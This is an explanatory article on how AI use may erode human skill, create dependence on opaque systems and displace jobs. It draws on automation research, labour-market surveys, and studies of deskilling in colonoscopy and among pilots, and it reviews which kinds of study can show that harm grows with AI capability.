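# Near-term risks that grow with AI capability: loss of understanding, dependence and job displacement

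## What the three risks are and why they are expected to grow

Loss of understanding, dependence on opaque systems and job displacement are three harms that may follow when people hand work to artificial intelligence (AI). They mainly concern general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, which can write, translate, program or analyse data without being designed separately for each task. All three harms can arise even when the systems work well. Many researchers expect them to grow with capability, meaning what a system can do when used skilfully, not how many people use it.

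Loss of understanding means that people know less about work they are still responsible for. A student who has a chatbot write her essays may get good marks and still be unable to build an argument on her own. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. The habit is old and often harmless, as with using a calculator, but it does damage when the person still needs the skill. Experienced workers may lose abilities they once had (deskilling), and beginners may never acquire them because AI did the exercises they would have learned from (never-skilling).

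A system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot find out why it gave a particular output. People depend on such a system when they would lose a lot of time, money and output by giving it up. For example, a letting agency might use a model to screen would-be tenants. Carlini (2025) points out in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay on the harms he expects from AI, that applicants whom these models wrongly reject have no way to learn the reason. The agency may not know the reason either. If it has also let go of the staff who used to read the applications, it cannot easily stop using the model.

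Displacement is the loss of work to AI, through dismissals or reduced hiring. A bank that answers most of its calls with a language model needs fewer people on the phones. It may dismiss nobody and instead leave posts empty as people quit, which means fewer jobs to apply for even though no employee lost one to AI.

### Harm without a malfunction or a malicious user

Writers on AI risk long divided harms into misuse, where someone uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses harms that arise when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, which they called structural risks. They cite the European railway network before the First World War. On one contested reading, its interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast,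 all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended. Their AI examples include labour displacement, which follows if AI makes it more attractive to spend money on machines than on wages.

Restricting access or punishing the culprit can help against misuse, and better engineering can help against accidents, but these measures don't help much when the risk comes from everybody's incentives. For example, an employer that keeps training juniors in work that a model does for less bears the full cost, while rivals can later hire the people it trained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in such situations, a change in one party's behaviour leaves the level of risk roughly unchanged.

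Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, belongs to the malfunctions. Systemic risks are those that result from the wide deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, for models that pose risks of large-scale harm.)

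Bengio and colleagues list two entries under systemic risks. The first is labour market impacts, which covers displacement. The second is risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. Loss of understanding belongs under autonomy, since people who cannot follow a question cannot decide it well. They discuss cognitive offloading there, citing a colonoscopy study among others, and say this research is at an early stage. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

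Bengio and colleagues do not give dependence on opaque systems a separate entry. They cover part of it under automation bias, and they list the difficulty of explaining model outputs among the technical obstacles to managing risk. They also mention that weakened judgement could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they label such society-wide effects highly speculative.

Other harms may grow with capability. The same paper lists cyberattacks, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and Carlini adds mass surveillance and the concentration of wealth and power.

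### How a better system can produce all three

A small accountancy firm might start using a model to prepare tax returns. At first the model makes frequent mistakes, so the accountants check every line, which keeps their knowledge fresh. Then a better model comes out, and mistakes become rare. The firm now delegates whole returns to it, because this saves money and months of correct results are a fair reason for trust. The accountants prepare fewer returns themselves, and they check less because hours of checking turn up no errors.

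The staff begin to get worse at doing the job without the AI. Meanwhile, the firm hires fewer trainees, who used to prepare the simple returns. After some years, the firm would struggle to go back to manual work because hardly anyone has been trained to do it. The partners therefore keep the model even if its price rises or its occasional errors start to worry them, and they give it more work when an improved version appears.

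The mechanism is hard to interrupt because no one involved is acting foolishly. Commercial pressure adds to it. Carlini expects firms to replace employees with AI even where the employees would do the job better, because the systems are cheap and available around the clock. He also observed, in March 2025, that people who don't know how to do a task will usually admit it and then learn, whereas a model attempts the task anyway and gives no warning when it fails.

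Still, each step in this argument is an empirical claim that could turn out false. The accountants might spend the hours they save on difficult cases and get better at those. The partners might keep trainees on manual returns for a year. Cheaper returns might bring in so many new clients that the firm needs as many people as before.

### The ironies of automation

The part of this mechanism that concerns skill predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She began with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

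Taking over from an automated process requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. Someone who has spent months only watching an automated process may perform like an inexperienced operator again. Yet people usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Only watching also weakens their knowledge of the process, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

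Bainbridge also foresaw never-skilling, though she did not use the word. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and there was concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty arises if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", since the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

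Her last irony bears most directly on how the risk grows with capability. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in training their operators. She suggested remedies, including a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control.

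It is unclear how far Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies to office work. Her hardest cases involve seconds or minutes, and she granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An accountant with a week to find an error is better placed than a pilot. But a plant has alarms and physical limits, while a plausible but wrong paragraph in a contract triggers no alarm.

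Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to AI. She describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. The count shows that the problem is real but leaves out accidents that automation prevented.

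Endsley adds opacity to Bainbridge's list. Engineers wrote the rules of older control systems and could inspect them, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and an update may change that behaviour without the user's knowledge. People also judge their own alertness badly. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported greater complacency. Her opening claim that AI is still not very intelligent is outdated, but the conundrum does not depend on it and, if anything, applies more strongly to better systems.

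A more reliable system may reduce or increase the total loss from failures. Suppose people delegate *n* jobs to a system, it fails on a share *p* of them, and each failure causes a loss *L*. The expected loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. A better system lowers *p*, but Bainbridge and Endsley give reasons to think that *L* rises, because fewer people can catch or repair a failure, and that *n* rises as trust grows. If the failure rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand while the loss per failure grows fivefold, the expected loss on a fixed number of jobs halves. If the loss per failure grows twentyfold, the expected loss doubles. Neither Bainbridge nor Endsley gives figures that would settle which case is closer to the truth.

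### Who expects what

The disagreement is best documented for jobs. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts the prominent views into three groups, the alarmed, the patient and the excited. He traces their disagreement to two questions: how fast AI improves and spreads through workplaces, and whether it creates new work quickly enough to replace the work it takes over.

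Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the figure of one half in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but there he wrote that AI would "disrupt" these jobs. He argues that earlier machines improved over decades and affected particular sectors, so displaced workers could find work elsewhere, whereas AI is improving within years and affects junior staff in many fields at once. Carlini more cautiously forecasts at least a 10% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% within five years of March 2025 if governments and society do not intervene.

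Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, that Amodei had since shifted his framing. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). That counts against the fastest version of the forecast, but cannot yet refute a version that runs to 2030.

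Some people expect adjustment to AI to take decades, as it did with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, presents a version of this view in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, and it took about 40 years to rearrange factories, training and labour law around electricity. Narayanan also distinguishes capability from reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds consistently and whether it can detect its own failures. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically over roughly two years of model releases, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

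*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies this outlook to the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along. In the keynote, Narayanan explains that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. It is still people's job to decide what to build and to understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

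Some people who expect job displacement to be slow also point to limits of the technology itself. One example, which Tawil described in April 2026, is their argument that models do not keep learning from their work as employees do. Faster technical progress would weaken that argument, but not the argument that organisations are slow to change.

Optimists think better AI systems will do workers more good than harm. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about. Others, such as the economist David Autor, think it is possible if institutions steer AI towards making workers' remaining tasks more valuable. Tawil describes three routes to new jobs: employers rebuild jobs around the tasks AI cannot do, consumers spend what they save on services they want from a person, and new kinds of business appear. He cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation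 between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23% because they used the machines to make new products. But automation can reduce employment where demand is nearly fixed. If one employee overseeing four checkout kiosks replaces four cashiers, shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries, so the shop needs fewer staff.

One can be similarly optimistic about the other two harms. A capable model can serve as a patient tutor, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI can make complex topics more accessible and that offloading work to it can free mental effort for other things. Carlini worries partly that managers will give AI tasks beyond its abilities, which should happen less often as systems improve. Bainbridge would reply that people are least prepared for failures that are rare.

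Someone can be optimistic about jobs and still worry about the loss of skill. Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become something like crane operators, who leave the heavy lifting to the machine and stay in control of it. This is reassuring about employment, but it requires people who understand the work well enough to control the machine, and Bainbridge argues that operating the machine erodes that understanding. Employment figures would not change if accountants kept their jobs as supervisors of a model, even if few of them could recognize an incorrect tax return after ten years.

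## Deciding what would show that a harm grows with capability

Suppose tax inspectors found more errors in the returns that accountancy firms filed in 2026 than in those from 2023. AI models improved greatly over those years, but they also became much cheaper, and many more firms began using them. The increase in errors could therefore be due to better models or to wider adoption, meaning how many people or firms use AI and for how much of their work. If the firms would have made just as many errors, or more, by using the 2023 models as heavily, then the harm grew with adoption, and the better models may even have limited it.

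If the errors come from heavy use of models that anyone can already buy, holding back stronger models will not help much, but limiting what staff may delegate could.

### Capability, price and adoption rose together

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best model scored 39% in late 2023 and experts with doctorates scored 65%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that models overtook the experts within about a year. They warn that benchmark scores overstate what a model can do at work, partly because models seem to have memorised some of the test material.

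Prices fell at the same time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

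This is a measure of capability per dollar. It holds the score fixed, so it shows how much cheaper an existing ability has become but does not detect new abilities. It is also an average across five benchmarks. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, and they fell fastest just after a model first reached a score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. None of these figures includes the pay of the person who writes the instructions and checks the result, so the full cost of delegating a task has probably fallen more slowly.

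AI adoption is hard to measure. The US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share at about 10% by late 2025, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 25.0% as the latest figure in December 2026. Treating these figures as one series would imply that adoption rose to two and a half times its earlier level in about a year.

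Much of that growth comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and then about use in "any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share jumped to about 18% with the broader question, and grew from there to 25%. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Some businesses may answer that differently, so even the latest figure needs some care.

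Surveys of employees give higher numbers. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier the shares were 10% and 45%, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share using AI daily grew by more than half, while the share using it at least a few times a year grew by less than a fifth.

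For the harms considered here, the amount of work done with AI matters more than the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week delegates almost nothing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports survey estimates that in May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but for only 6.3% of total work hours. Counting the firms that use AI has a similar weakness, because a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

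Capability drives some of this adoption. The accountancy firm described earlier handed over whole tax returns because the model had improved. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, explain only part of the variation in who uses AI and for what. Managers matter too. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently.

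An assessor should therefore ask whether a better model does more harm for the same amount of use, and whether people use it more because it is better. Either would count as harm growing with capability, but extra use caused by a price cut or a manager's order would not.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The formula for expected loss given earlier, *n* × *p* × *L*, put the effect of weaker checking into *L*, the loss per failure. It helps to separate checking out:

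uncaught errors = tasks delegated × error rate × share of errors not caught

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Tasks delegated | Error rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Uncaught errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Better system, far more delegation | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 70 |
| Better system, somewhat more delegation | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 |
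| Better system, far more delegation, careful checking | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 85 (85%) | 15 |

In the second row, the system makes a tenth as many errors per task, yet 70 errors get through instead of 20, because staff delegate twenty times as much work and catch half as large a share of the errors. In the last two rows, the same system does less harm than the old one because staff either delegate less or check more.

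Total uncaught errors rise only if delegation grows by a larger factor than the rate of uncaught errors falls. With the older system, 2% of tasks end in an uncaught error (5% × 40%). With the better system and lax checking, 0.35% do (0.5% × 70%). That rate is about 5.7 times lower, so the total rises here only if more than about 5,700 tasks are delegated.

An office that logs only the errors its staff catch would record 30 in both rows, even though the number of uncaught errors had more than tripled. To find the share that staff miss, someone has to audit a sample of finished work or plant errors.

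It also matters who did the other 19,000 tasks before. If people did them and left uncaught errors in 1%, that made 190 errors on top of the older system's 20, so the total fell from 210 to 70. If nobody did them, the total rose from 20 to 70, and the firm has to weigh the 50 extra errors against the value of the extra work.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though a wrong drug dose is worse than a misspelt name. It also covers only part of the three harms, because people can lose skills or jobs to a system that makes no errors. Hours of practice lost would be a better measure for skill, and hours of paid work lost would be a better measure for displacement.

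### How harm might change as systems improve

Harm might rise steadily. For example, each new model could take over a few more of the tasks trainees used to do, so each year's trainees would learn a little less than the previous year's.

The harm might also rise and then fall. Suppose a third system makes one error in 2,000 tasks and the staff have stopped checking its work. It would leave 10 uncaught errors in 20,000 tasks, compared with 20 for the first system and 70 for the second. The number falls because the firm has already handed over all its tasks and stopped checking, so further gains in accuracy can only reduce errors. The worst period would then come when a system is good enough for people to trust it but still makes a fair number of mistakes. This reasoning would not apply to skills, since people do not regain lost practice when the model improves.

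A harm might also appear only once capability passes a threshold. A company may keep its night shift of support staff while a model fails on one call in fifty, because somebody has to take the failed calls, but close the shift when the model fails on one in a thousand. Years of progress would then have no visible effect on jobs until a small improvement had a large effect. Benchmark results can improve long before models reach such a threshold. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At 80% reliability, the tasks it can complete are only about a quarter as long, and few employers would leave even a system that reliable unsupervised.

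A harm may also not grow at all. The same paper cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. Generative AI might differ because it takes over composing an argument as well as doing the arithmetic, but the paper leaves that question open.

With only one measurement before an improvement and one after, researchers cannot distinguish a steady rise in harm from a rise that is about to reverse, or from the first sign of a threshold. They need to measure the harm at three or more levels of capability, and even then they can infer little about systems much stronger than those they studied.

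### What different kinds of study can show

Opinion surveys are the weakest evidence about cause. People can report how often they use AI, but they judge their own skills poorly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), most people who use AI frequently report no change in mental effort. That may be true, but people who had slowly stopped checking AI's work might give the same answer. Forecasts are the weakest part of these surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

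A before-and-after comparison at least measures an outcome, such as the share of errors that staff catch, but other things change too. Critics of the colonoscopy study that Bengio and colleagues cite pointed out that the patients examined before AI was introduced differed from those examined afterward in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds.

Researchers can account for changes that affect everyone, such as a recession, by comparing people exposed to AI with people who are not. But the two groups may differ for other reasons. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs found weaker payroll growth in the parts of the economy that use AI most. Those industries might have been cutting back anyway, perhaps because they had hired too many people a few years earlier.

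Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Researchers measure how an outcome changed in a group that got AI, measure the change over the same period in a group that did not, and subtract the second change from the first. In another invented example, two sets of accountancy firms each have 1,000 trainees in 2024. By 2026 the firms that adopted AI have lost 100 trainees and the others have lost 40, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 60 trainees.

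This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier years. Suppose the adopters went from 1,060 trainees in 2022 to 1,000 in 2024, before they had any AI, while the other firms had 1,000 in both years. This difference is called a prior trend, and here it could account for the whole estimate. Matching changes in earlier years would be reassuring but not conclusive, because something else may have affected the adopters just as AI arrived.

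A common variant compares people who adopt AI earlier with people who adopt it later. This can mislead when the reason for adopting also affects the outcome. If students turn to AI when they start to struggle, their marks would have fallen anyway, and researchers may wrongly attribute the fall to AI.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should differ only by luck at the start. What the trial shows depends on what the comparison group does. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing what people retain after using AI to check factual claims. Some participants practise with AI, some practise without it and some do an unrelated activity. Later, all of them judge new claims without AI. Suppose the AI group then gets 70% right, those who practised alone get 78% and those who did not practise get 65%. A researcher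 who compared the AI group only with people who did not practise would see a benefit, while one who compared it only with people who practised alone would see a disadvantage. Neither comparison would prove that anyone had become worse than they were at the start.

Trattner separates this from what he calls tool-removal cost, the immediate gap between performance with the tool and without it. If the AI group scores 90% with the tool and 70% without it, the 20-point gap measures how much the tool helps now. People who had lost no skill could show the same gap.

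An ordinary randomised trial compares one AI system with none, so it can show that the system does harm but not whether a better one would do more. To find that out, researchers need to vary the quality of the AI, for example by randomly assigning people to a weak, middling or strong model with the same interface, price and instructions. If everyone has to delegate the same number of tasks, the trial shows how error rates and checking change with model quality. If people can choose how much to delegate, it also shows how much more they use a better model. Ideally, participants would not know which model they had, and the trial would last long enough for them to form habits, since trust can take months to build.

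This ranking covers evidence about cause, and a large, careful difference-in-differences study can be worth more than a small trial on an artificial task. A trial may not be possible for jobs, because random assignment gives a reliable answer only if what happens to one participant does not affect another. A worker who loses a job at one firm may take one that somebody else would have had.

Good studies also take time. A two-year trial may report on a model that nobody uses any more. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. An assessor will often have to act on weaker designs, and can allow for their faults by putting a few questions to each study:

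- Did the researchers measure the harm itself, or ask people what they thought about it?
- Which AI system did people use, and how does it compare with current ones?
- How much work did people delegate, and did that change when the system improved?
- What would the people, or the tasks, have been doing without AI?
- Were the groups already drifting apart before AI arrived?
- If the study is about skill, did people take the test without AI, on new material and after a delay?
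- How many levels of AI quality did the researchers compare?

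## Testing whether experienced professionals lose skill

To find out whether people lose a skill by using AI, researchers measure their unassisted performance before and after a period of using it. The first measurement is often missing because employers rarely test their staff just before a new tool arrives.

Colonoscopy is the main exception. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors used this rate to measure quality before AI arrived, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. Clinics can now buy software that analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything suspicious.

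### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the colonoscopy study that Bengio and colleagues cite, covers four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. After installation, the AI was on some days and off others, on a random schedule. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the AI-free days of the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

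The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, which is about 21% of its starting value. People often misreport this as a 6% fall, which would have taken the rate only to 26.7%. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made this mistake in a letter to the journal about the study.

Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The odds of detection are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing, so a detection rate of 28.4% means odds of about 0.40. The odds afterwards were 0.69 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. With a starting rate of 28.4%, that interval corresponds to a later rate between about 17% and 26%.

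Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those on AI days, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

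With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was lower than their rate before they had any AI, although the difference could be chance. But in randomised trials, similar software has raised the rate by about eight points on average. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. Alternatively, something else, such as the workload or the patients from the waiting list, may have lowered the rate on every day of the second period. A comparison with clinics that never got the AI could have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had no such group.

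Most of the fall also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have dropped only to about 26%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the best-performing centres could partly be regression to the mean, with ordinary months following a few unusually good ones.

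Margondai and colleagues repeat another objection from the published criticism, that the study's secondary outcomes should have declined significantly if doctors were losing skill, but did not. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by nearly the same proportion, and the drop in adenomas per examination narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could have changed by almost half.

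In their reply to the letters, the Polish team called their own work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

### No lasting change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was completely removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the two results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

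The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was significant. Three of the six did worse after the AI than before it, and three did better.

The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. The doctors with the highest rates happened to do most of the examinations in that last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the increase from 31.9% to 36.3% remained (an odds ratio of 1.03).

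| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Their unassisted examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma or cancer of any size | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI during the second measurement | Off that day, on other days | Removed altogether |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
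| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Later rate this allows | 17% to 26% | 23% to 31% |

Both studies are consistent with a fall from 28% to somewhere between 23% and 26%, because their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. The Norwegian study therefore does not refute the Polish finding of deskilling. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that if the true effects were identical, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 7% of the time. The Norwegian result does count against a lasting loss as large as the central Polish estimate of 0.69, which lies outside its interval, but it cannot exclude a smaller loss that could still matter to patients.

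### Why the two studies might differ

The doctors may have missed only small growths. The Polish measure includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one excludes growths under 5 millimetres. If doctors accustomed to the AI began to overlook tiny adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate would not. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland stayed level, which fits this explanation. Missing only very small growths would also do less harm, since they rarely become dangerous.

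Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, so they may have searched less carefully when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors had months to return to their old habits. On this view the effect is real but temporary, and might be better described as a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused. Averaging over the whole last phase could also hide a dip in the first weeks after the AI was removed.

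However, a Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of a centre's examination rooms and followed detection for three years, so AI was also in regular use alongside unassisted work. They analysed 4,712 examinations, which were performed by 53 doctors according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had found many adenomas from the start continued to improve.

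The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, although everyone in that study was experienced. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas without the AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues matched patients on known characteristics instead of assigning them at random, so the patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Either way, a steady detection rate does not prove that doctors are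 still finding the growths that matter most.

Ordinary learning could also hide a loss of skill. In Japan, the doctors had three years to improve. In Norway, the average gap between first-phase and last-phase examinations was 17 months for the less experienced group and almost ten months for the experienced group. In Poland, the comparison spans six months and the doctors had decades of practice, so learning is unlikely to have affected it much.

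In Norway too, the mix of patients changed: among those seen by the experienced doctors, the share who came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, compared with about a quarter of those who come with symptoms. This shift alone would lower the detection rate by a little under one percentage point, which is most of the small fall that Pedersen and colleagues saw. They did not adjust the experienced group's odds ratio for this shift.

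No one has run the trial that would settle whether experienced professionals lose skill when they use AI. It would assign each doctor to work with or without AI for about a year, rather than varying AI use by day, and then test all the doctors without AI, both immediately and some months later.

### What pilots could still do by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

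The pilots could still fly the plane by hand. During the arrival, they went off course on only one of 96 assigned courses. They missed assigned speeds somewhat more often than with the autopilot, but the difference in that phase of the flight was not statistically significant.

The pilots had far more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. When they had to navigate without the computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing if they couldn't see the runway. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the whole sequence without a navigation error.

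Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots, and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, yet 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 let the plane come close to a stall. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with strange instrument readings did no better than the others.

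Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so they could not confirm what looks like a loss of skill. All 16 had trained in the older way of navigating and none still practised it, so forgetting is the natural explanation. But some of them may never have been good at it, and a total airspeed failure would be hard for anyone. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment that did establish the pilots' earlier skill. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their handling of the controls had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, so the results may not apply to pilots who supervise an autopilot.

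Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had 16 pilots and did not test attention experimentally, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots let their minds wander more.

The findings on pilots may apply better to people who work with language models than the findings on endoscopists do. The colonoscopy software takes over part of a visual search, while an engineer or lawyer who delegates to a model mostly hands over the kind of thinking the pilots struggled with, such as planning the next step and diagnosing a fault. This is an argument by analogy and needs testing in those professions.

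### Other professions, and what people fear

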